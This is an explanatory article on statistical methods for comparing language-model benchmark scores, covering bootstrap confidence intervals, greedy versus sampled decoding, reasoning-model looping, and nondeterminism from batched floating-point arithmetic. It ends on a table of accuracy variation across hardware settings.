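# Bootstrap confidence intervals and significance tests for comparing language models under greedy decoding

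## What a benchmark score estimates and why it is uncertain

Researchers compare language models mainly by their scores on the same test. They often run each model once with greedy decoding, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers, and then attach a confidence interval to each score or to the difference between two scores. The interval often comes from the bootstrap, a method Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, which repeatedly draws new sets of questions from the test's own questions and records how much the score changes. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the researchers call the difference statistically significant. Whether that conclusion is justified depends first on what the score estimates.

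### Items and accuracy

A benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks, called items. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, has 1,319 items in its test set. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, used GSM8K and three other benchmarks to test a method for improving models' reasoning. Their prompts led the model to write out its working and finish with a set phrase, as in "The answer is 18". An item scored 1 if the number after that phrase matched the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the mean of these scores. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, reached 34.19% without their method, or 451 of the 1,319 GSM8K items.

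Evaluators use GSM8K to measure a skill that extends beyond its particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that evaluate AI. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance the specific skill they intend to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct". For GSM8K, that might be solving arithmetic problems in words, and the 1,319 items are a small part of what such a skill covers.

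### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because each token becomes part of the input for later steps, one different token early on can change the final answer.

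*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates decoding with a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one for each token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. Greedy decoding takes the longest piece, while sampled decoding takes whichever piece a randomly thrown dart hits. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, greedy decoding picks the 0.45 token every time, and sampled decoding picks it 45% of the time.

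The temperature, T, changes the token probabilities before sampling, because the software divides every logit by T before applying softmax. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities in the example become roughly 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and at high temperatures they approach equality. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is also called temperature 0. In principle, the same model and prompt always give the same answer under greedy decoding, so one run over a benchmark yields one fixed row of zeros and ones.

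### Fixed items or a sample of items

If two models' outputs are fixed in this way and the benchmark's items are the only ones that matter, the gap between the models is a known number. For example, if one model gets 660 of 1,221 items right and the other gets 622, the gap is 38 items, or 3.1 percentage points, and a significance test is unnecessary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two examples where this view is appropriate: a driving theory test with a published list of questions, and important open problems. Solving one famous open problem is a meaningful result even though the sample size is one.

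Most benchmarks are used to estimate how well a model would do on similar items beyond the ones they contain. Another month of work on GSM8K would have produced more problems, some easier and some harder, and every model's accuracy would have been slightly different. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating a benchmark's items as a random draw from a super-population, an imagined, infinitely large set of possible items. The quantity of interest is μ, the model's average score over the super-population. Accuracy on the benchmark estimates μ, with an error that depends on which items were drawn.

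The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names the two targets in *New Report*, a 2026 overview of its work on evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular items in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar items. NIST compared estimates of both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and noted that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy still had nonzero width because a model can answer the same question differently on different trials. NIST lets the evaluator choose the target but wants the evaluator to state it.

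One objection to the super-population is that nobody drew the items at random. People write them, or collect them from exams and websites, and then filter them. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that random-sampling assumptions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy or check. I would not be surprised if most benchmarks, strictly speaking, fail to satisfy them.

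The assumption is still useful, but an interval based on it accounts only for chance in which items were drawn. It does not widen if the items share some quirk that favours one model, or if one model saw the items during training. The International Network's guidance addresses those risks separately, for example by choosing benchmarks with diverse items and keeping questions or answers private. The interval therefore usually understates the total uncertainty. If an ideal random draw could easily produce the gap between two models, the gap is weak evidence that they differ in the wider skill. Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, something other than skill may have caused the gap.

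### Data noise and prediction noise

The choice of items is one source of variation in a score. With sampled decoding there is another, since the model may answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller separates them by writing the score on item *i* as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the expected score, the model's average on item i over repeated runs, and ε_i is the random difference between the score on a particular run and that average. If a model gets an item right in 70% of runs, x_i is 0.7. Each run still scores either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

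Now pick an item at random from the super-population and run the model on it once. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits the variance of the score into two parts:

total variance = variance across items of the expected score + mean variance within items

or, in symbols, Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²], where σ_i² is the variance of ε_i. Wang calls the variation across items data noise and the variation within items prediction noise.

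Miller works through a case in which the expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across items is then 1/12 and the mean variance within items is 1/6, for a total of 1/4, so prediction noise accounts for two thirds of the variance. The variance of the accuracy is this total divided by the number of items, which is 0.0025 for 100 items. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

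Averaging over many runs per item shrinks prediction noise towards zero, but only adding more items reduces data noise. Rerunning the same benchmark doesn't reveal data noise, since the items are the same each time, so an analyst has to infer it from how much the scores vary between items. Greedy decoding removes prediction noise to the extent that it is deterministic, but it doesn't remove data noise.

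A small example from Wang shows data noise on its own. Two models answer the same 100 true/false questions, and model A gets 50 right while model B gets 52. Both models are deterministic, so a second run would reproduce these results. If each new question has a 0.5 probability of being one that A answers correctly, the number A gets right in a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Another set of 100 questions could easily have given A 47 or 54. B's two-question lead is well within this variation, so it doesn't establish that B is better.

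### Standard errors, intervals and tests

The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have across many repetitions of the measurement, here with new items each time. For an accuracy p on n independent items, each scored 0 or 1, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points for model A.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method designed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. When n is large, the usual formula is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the interval for A runs from 40.2% to 59.8%. Coverage is the share of repeated measurements in which the method actually captures the true value, and it can fall below 95% when the method's assumptions fail.

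In a comparison, the null hypothesis is normally that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions are true. If A and B succeed on unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of their gap is about 7.1 points, and a gap of 2 points has a p-value of about 0.78. Researchers call a result significant at the 5% level when the p-value is 0.05 or less. If the assumptions hold, about 5% of comparisons between equally good models will still give a significant result.

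The other assumptions deserve as much attention as the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value may be small because there is a real gap or because the researcher ran several comparisons and reported the most favourable one. A large p-value is compatible with no gap but also with many other gaps, so it does not show that two models are equally good.

A paired comparison subtracts the two models' scores item by item before averaging. This removes the shared variation caused by differences in item difficulty, which often makes the standard error smaller. In Wang's example, the most favourable case for B is that it correctly answers every question A does, plus two more. The standard error of the gap then drops from 7.1 points to 1.4, but the gap is still only about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 required for significance. Wang's conclusion therefore does not depend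 on how the two sets of correct answers overlap.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. If a hundred teams each drew their own 100 questions and computed their own interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain A's true accuracy. The 95% is not the probability that A's true accuracy lies between 40.2% and 59.8%, because the true accuracy is a fixed number that is either in that range or not. Calculating a probability for one particular interval requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each accuracy was before the test.

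Experience seems to do little to prevent this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, including the 95% probability reading. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and more experienced respondents did no better. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's design, so 2% may be too low, but studies with other questions also found frequent errors.

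### The procedure in full

A researcher runs each model once on the same benchmark with greedy decoding and scores every item 0 or 1. The researcher then draws a bootstrap resample, a set of the same size taken from the observed items with replacement, and recomputes the accuracy or the gap between the models. Repeating this many times produces a spread of results that gives a 95% interval, which the researcher uses to make a claim about which model is better. Liu and colleagues followed these steps for their reasoning method. On StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes/no questions, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 58.52% ± 6.55 without the method and 63.32% ± 6.11 with it. On the 1,221 items of CommonsenseQA, it scored 50.94% ± 2.78 without the method and 54.05% ± 2.78 with it. They judged the intervals too wide, relative to the differences, for conclusive claims of significance, but noted that the method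 beat standard greedy decoding on every benchmark. However, their intervals describe each method's accuracy separately rather than the gap between the two methods on the same items, which is what the claim is about.

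## What greedy decoding fixes and what it leaves free

A greedy rerun should give the same answers, so the ± after a greedy score refers to data noise. Its width depends largely on the number of items. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the margin was about ±6 points on StrategyQA and on AQuA, which has 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, and ±3 points or less on the larger CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

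Liu and colleagues also tried sampled decoding on the same CommonsenseQA items, with five runs at each of four temperatures. Those intervals were far narrower, between ±0.19 and ±0.46 points, so they called their method's gains statistically significant. But all the runs used the same items, so the intervals leave out data noise and support only a claim about these 1,221 questions. The greedy interval of ±2.78 points is more informative about commonsense reasoning in general, even though it comes from a single run.

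### Why evaluators choose greedy decoding

Sampled decoding needs a random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws. A different seed gives different answers and usually a slightly different score. A researcher therefore has to decide how many seeds to run, and a careless or dishonest one could report only the best score. Greedy decoding needs no seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and software should be able to reproduce the answers, although small numerical differences between runs sometimes prevent this.

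*EVALOOOP* (2025), which tests how robustly models write programs, used greedy decoding for reproducibility. The average score across 13 models was almost the same with greedy decoding (6.38) as with sampled decoding (6.37). *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether models can turn tree-shaped expressions into text and back, found that greedy decoding removed the variation between seeds and also gave the best score. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 35.7% with greedy decoding and 13.9% at a temperature of 1.

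Greedy decoding also takes less compute than repeated sampling. One greedy run of GSM8K takes 1,319 answers, while sampling 128 answers per item, as one study discussed below did, would take almost 169,000.

Greedy decoding also ignores how concentrated a model's probabilities are, since dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which token is most likely. This helps when a change to a model might make it more confident without making it more knowledgeable. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) tests a training penalty that pushes a model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, and scores the result with greedy decoding. On 500 GSM8K problems, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over five training runs rose from 49.1% without the penalty to 58.2% with the strongest one. Because greedy decoding doesn't sample, the gain can't come merely from drawing fewer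 unlikely tokens.

Wang gives an example of how sampled scores can mislead. Model A has a 60% chance of getting each item right and model B has a 90% chance, so their sampled accuracies are 30 points apart. Yet if each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%. If the answers are single tokens, greedy decoding also gives both models 100%.

### Miller's objection to lowering the temperature

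Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to make scores less noisy, and supports this with two small examples in which the model answers each true/false question with a single token.

The first example uses the case described earlier, in which the model's chance of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, with a variance of 1/12. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the more likely answer, so every item with a probability above 0.5 scores 1 on every run and every other item scores 0. This removes the prediction noise, but half of the items now score 1 and half score 0, so the data noise, which is the variance across items, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

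One sampled answer per item also has a total variance of 1/4, so a greedy run is exactly as noisy as a single sampled run, although Miller leaves this comparison implicit. With 100 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points for both. Greedy decoding is noisier only than methods that reduce prediction noise without changing data noise. Averaging two sampled answers per item lowers the standard error to 4.1 points, and averaging four lowers it to 3.5. The standard error approaches a limit of 2.9 points as the number of samples grows. For single-token answers, an evaluator can reach that limit without generating any text by using the probability of the correct token as the item's score.

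The tie in this example occurs because a score that can only be 0 or 1 and has average p has variance p(1 − p), however that variance divides between data noise and prediction noise. When greedy and sampled accuracy are equal, one run of either therefore has the same standard error. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, show something similar for gaps between models. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Wang notes that answers with written-out reasoning are an exception at low temperature.

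In Miller's second example, greedy decoding changes the average as well. The probability of a correct answer ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across items, so sampled accuracy is 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above 0.5, so greedy accuracy is 3/4. The variance across items rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16, which is still slightly below the total variance of a single sampled answer, 2/9. The shift of 8.3 points is a more serious problem, because adding items to the benchmark will not shrink it. If the model's users will receive sampled answers, a greedy score of 75% overstates how often those answers will be right.

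### Greedy accuracy and sampled accuracy are different quantities

Greedy decoding gives the model's most likely answer when the answer is a single token, but not necessarily when the model writes out its working first. Suppose a model can begin a solution in four ways. The most likely opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while the other three have probabilities of 0.2 each and lead to the right one. Sampled decoding gets the item right 60% of the time, and greedy decoding gets it wrong every time. On other items greedy decoding can do better than sampling, so the size of the difference for a given model and benchmark has to be measured.

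In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on several benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and many times at a temperature of 1. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and on MMLU-Redux (3,000 multiple-choice questions across many subjects). The sampled figures are averages over 128 runs for GSM8K and HumanEval and 32 runs for MMLU-Redux.

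| Model | GSM8K greedy | GSM8K sampled | HumanEval greedy | HumanEval sampled | MMLU-Redux greedy | MMLU-Redux sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 | 52.1 | 49.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 82.9 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
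| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

On benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2, greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in every case except Llama-3-8B on MMLU-Redux. The differences were small on multiple-choice questions and large on programming, where one bad token can break a program. Sampling usually did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests that Song and colleagues describe as comparatively simple.

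Switching from greedy to sampled decoding changes some models' scores more than others, which can reverse a comparison. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B beats Yi-1.5-6B by 9.0 points with greedy decoding and loses to it by 1.1 points with sampled decoding. Even without pairing, the standard error of the greedy gap is only about 1.6 points, so the gap would be highly significant under any reasonable test. That result would be correct for greedy decoding but useless to someone who plans to run the two models at a temperature of 1. Resampling the items can't reveal the problem, because every resample draws from the same greedy answers.

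Song and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of decoding ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.87 on MMLU-Redux, 0.78 on HumanEval and 0.71 on GSM8K. Most pairs of models therefore kept their order, but in rankings this short a few swaps can change which model comes out ahead.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of these differences. First, Song and colleagues sampled from the full range of tokens at a temperature of 1, and milder settings tend to produce smaller differences. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model, found greedy accuracy about 3 points above sampled accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.8. Second, some of Song and colleagues' runs varied more than they should have. If a model answers 1,319 items independently,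 the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs can't exceed about 1.4 points, yet they report 2.5 for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. Something that affected many items at once probably differed between the runs.

The result of a comparison can also hold when the decoding method changes. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA, the unmodified model's accuracy fell from 50.9% with greedy decoding to 45.4% at a temperature of 1. Their method led by 3.1 points with greedy decoding and by 2.0 to 3.3 points at the four other temperatures.

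### Reasoning models

Song and colleagues tested models that predate the spread of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Some reasoning models do considerably worse with greedy decoding than with sampling. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.7% on a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. It explains that such models easily fall into loops or run out of space before they reach an answer.

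Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, scored their trained versions of the same model with both greedy and sampled decoding. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the two accuracies differed by 12 to 18 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the other model they trained, the difference was at most 1.7 points. *Beyond Sharpening*, however, reports 12.7% and 31.5% for that model. Training may explain the disagreement, since the same paper shows the model's greedy accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rising from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 training steps. An evaluator can't assume that the difference measured for one model will hold for a later version of it.

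In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, 76% of answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation looped, compared with 37% from the 32-billion-parameter one. Harder problems generally led to more looping. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the rate was 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

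One mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose explains why greedy decoding is so prone to repetition. Suppose that in the training data the writer makes progress 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The model has learned how to restate facts but has not learned which of five possible next steps is right, so it spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each a probability of 0.14. Restating is now the most probable single action, at 0.30, so greedy decoding picks it and may well pick it again at the next similar point. Sampled decoding would try one of the five steps 70% of the time. Pipis and colleagues stress that a higher temperature only works around the problem, since the model still gives too little probability to the correct step.

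Greedy decoding can also fail without looping. *Scrouting* (2026) tested a model that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, the model scored 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sampled answer at a temperature of 0.9. It returned a result on 21% of tasks with greedy decoding and 72% with sampling. The results it returned were somewhat better under greedy decoding, but there were too few of them to match the sampled score.

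These failures mostly involve small models, and some evidence suggests that stronger ones are less sensitive. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini 3 models on writing code for 3D objects. For Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, result quality was indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. At 0, its reasoning rose sharply to about 63,000 tokens per task, so greedy decoding doesn't always save compute. Heavy compression can cause similar failures in a larger model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights reduced to two bits each. Switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised its score from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of answers with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%.

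Providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Greedy decoding is possible only where the provider lets users control the temperature. In *3DCodeBench*'s tests, Gemini 3 accepted any value from 0 to 2, with a documented default of 1. An evaluator who sets it to 0 is therefore testing the model at a setting that most of its users never use.

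### Averaging several sampled answers

The main alternative to greedy decoding is to sample several answers to each item and average their scores. This reduces prediction noise while keeping the model at its normal temperature. How much it helps depends on how large the prediction noise was.

Wang calculates how large an accuracy gap on HumanEval must be to be significant at the 5% level, for two models with accuracies around 50%. With one sampled answer per item and no pairing, the gap must be about 11 points. Either pairing the items or averaging many answers per item lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes most of the prediction noise. If greedy gaps are about as noisy as gaps from single sampled answers, as the CRUXEval measurements suggest, a paired greedy comparison on HumanEval would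 still need a gap of about 8 points. Rerunning the comparison wouldn't lower that threshold, because the answers would be the same.

Wang's second case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two versions of a model were trained differently from the same starting point, and one appeared to be ahead throughout. With one answer per item and a paired bootstrap, the gap was 1.7 times its standard error, a p-value of about 0.09. Averaging each item's score over five successive saved copies of each model raised the ratio to 3.5, a p-value of about 0.0005. Because this averages over a stretch of training rather than repeated answers from one copy, the result describes the two training methods over that stretch. It still shows that prediction noise can hide a difference between models, and Wang estimates that the standard error from prediction noise was about six times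 that from data noise here.

Few projects can collect dozens of answers per item, but the first few give most of the benefit. In Miller's first example, four answers per item achieve three quarters of the possible reduction in variance. In a July 2026 guide to intervals for language models, the company Indeed recommends three or five runs per item if the budget allows. Repeated answers to the same item are related, so resampling them also requires care.

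Average accuracy isn't always the right target either. Wang imagines one model that always solves half of the items and never solves the others, and another with a 10% chance of solving each item. The first has a much higher average, but if a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer from many attempts, as with formal proofs, the second will eventually solve every item while the first stays at 50%.

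Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that evaluators should stop judging models by one deterministic output per prompt, because a language model defines a distribution over answers and a single answer shows little of it. Their case is most convincing for safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer on one run in fifty, greedy decoding will probably produce a safe answer every time, and no interval computed from greedy answers will reflect that risk. The argument is weaker for average accuracy, because greedy accuracy is a good measure of how the model performs under greedy decoding.

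### When one greedy run is reasonable

Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at the new temperature. A company that will deploy a model with greedy decoding, for example to sort documents into categories, should test it that way, because sampled accuracy measures the model under a setting the company won't use.

Greedy decoding is also defensible when the budget covers only one answer per item, because a single sampled run with the same accuracy is just as noisy and harder to reproduce. This argument does not hold if greedy decoding makes one of the models repeat text in a loop, because the gap between the models then partly reflects how much greedy decoding lowers each one's accuracy.

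Repeating a small part of an experiment with sampled decoding can catch an effect that exists only under greedy decoding. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied whether inserting a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning changes how often it asks to use a tool. They ran their main experiments on open models with greedy decoding and about 1,000 problems per model and task. They then repeated part of the work at a temperature of 1 with 100 problems, using three models, two tasks and three seeds. The effect kept its direction in all 18 cases, although its size changed. A check this small can't establish how large an effect is under sampled decoding.

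### Prompts, length limits and answer extraction

Greedy decoding fixes how the software picks each token but leaves open the prompt, the output length limit and the automatic scoring method. Wang counts prompt format and answer extraction as further sources of prediction noise. Evaluators usually choose one setting for each and apply it to every item, so the bootstrap holds those settings constant and its confidence interval doesn't include the variation that other settings would cause.

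The first thing greedy decoding leaves free is the wording of the prompt. Changing a word alters the probabilities of every token that follows, and under greedy decoding even a small alteration can change the whole answer. In control experiments, Saxena and Upadhyay inserted a neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", into the models' reasoning. It usually made almost no difference to how often the models asked for a tool, with a median change of 0.9 points, but it lowered the rate by 31.4 points for Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA. The experiments measured tool requests rather than accuracy, but a benchmark score depends on wording in the same way.

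The chat template is also part of the input. It is the set of markers and standing instructions that the software puts around a question to separate the user's words from the model's. Model families use different templates. Even with greedy decoding, two teams can give the same model different input for the same question if they use different templates.

A length limit matters most for models that write long answers, and *Beyond Sharpening* shows how it can create a gap in scores. When unfinished answers counted as wrong, GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, appeared to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the evaluators instead made the model give an answer at the limit, the change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.5. Most of the apparent improvement had come from finishing in time, which could benefit users but isn't better mathematics.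 The problem isn't rare under greedy decoding. In one comparison from the same paper, 25.4% of greedy answers hit a limit of 8,192 tokens.

Finally, a model's score depends on whether a program can find the answer in its text. Indeed ran several models on the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, five times per question. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 63.6% when it answered directly and 46.2% when it reasoned first. The 95% interval for the change, −19.9 to −14.8 points, excludes zero, but formatting could explain the whole drop. The program couldn't extract an answer from 31% of the reasoned responses, compared with 2% of the direct ones, and it marked all of these as wrong. Among the responses it could read, about 67% of the reasoned answers and 65% of the direct ones were correct. This doesn't show that reasoning helped, because the readable responses may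 have been to easier questions.

Extraction doesn't always matter this much. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a strict program that looked for a set phrase and a lenient one that took the last number in the text gave accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. An evaluator can check whether extraction matters by counting, for each model, how many answers the program failed to read and how many hit the length limit. If those counts differ between two models by more than the gap in accuracy, the gap may have little to do with the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

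## Why two greedy runs can give different answers

Liu and colleagues assume that a greedy run would give the same output every time, so they report only the uncertainty from the choice of items. The rule that picks each token is deterministic, but it compares numbers that the computer has rounded, and the rounding can change from one run to the next. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked.

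### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers do most of a language model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with three-digit decimal numbers. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8. Adding that to 1230 gives 1276.8, which rounds to 1280, so the result depends on the order of addition.

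Real models use binary formats, which differ in how many digits they keep. FP32 keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, a common format for running models, keeps only 7. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. A model with 7 billion parameters performs billions of additions to produce one token, so a change in their order has many chances to alter the logits slightly.

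### Other requests change the order

Batching changes the order of the arithmetic. An inference engine, the software that runs a model, processes several requests together to keep the graphics processor (GPU) busy. It does the arithmetic with kernels, which are small GPU programs for operations such as multiplying matrices. Many kernels divide their work according to the batch size.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, give an example in which a GPU with two processing units sums a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If that row is the whole batch, the kernel splits it to use both units. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work for both units without splitting, so one unit adds a, b, c and d from left to right. The row's sum may therefore differ in its last digits between the two batches,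 even though its four numbers are the same.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation a user sees to changes in the server's load, which depends on other requests that the user neither controls nor sees. On this account, a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would give the same outputs. An older explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies unpredictably. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the order as depending on thread scheduling in this way. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the kernels models use to generate text almost never add numbers in order of arrival. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same bits every time.

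Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran passages through a model one at a time, twice, and the most likely token never changed. When they ran the same passages in a batch of 32, it sometimes changed. This suggests that the main cause is batching rather than thread timing, which should have made the two solo runs differ as well.

### From a near-tie to a different answer

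That experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to predict the next token at 32,640 positions in the passages. In FP16, batching changed the top token at 62 positions, or 0.19% of them. In all 62 cases, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all predictions. In a comparison of formats on one type of GPU, batching changed 320 predictions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

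At a rate of 0.19%, an answer of 500 tokens would contain about one changed token on average. That one token can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then under a realistic load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, after which most pairs diverged almost immediately.

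Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the whole chain on a much larger model. It gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and they split further after that.

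The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, since the new kernels still ran on many threads at once.

### How far the scores move

A change in wording often doesn't change the score. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) ran GSM8K with greedy decoding at three levels of server load, using the SGLang inference engine. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 of the 1,319 items, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 items and the answer on 16, with accuracy between 94.6% and 94.9%.

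*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found a similar effect from prefix caching, which saves time by reusing computations from earlier requests that began with the same text. Turning it on changed between 34% and 47% of GSM8K answers, depending on the model, but moved average accuracy by less than 1 point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of items went from right to wrong, and roughly as many or more went from wrong to right, which kept the net change small.

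Scores are much less stable when a reasoning model writes long answers to a small number of items. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two ordinary models. They ran each model with greedy decoding in all three number formats, and for each format they used all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 problems from the 2024 contest) and MATH-500.

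| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH-500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH-500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

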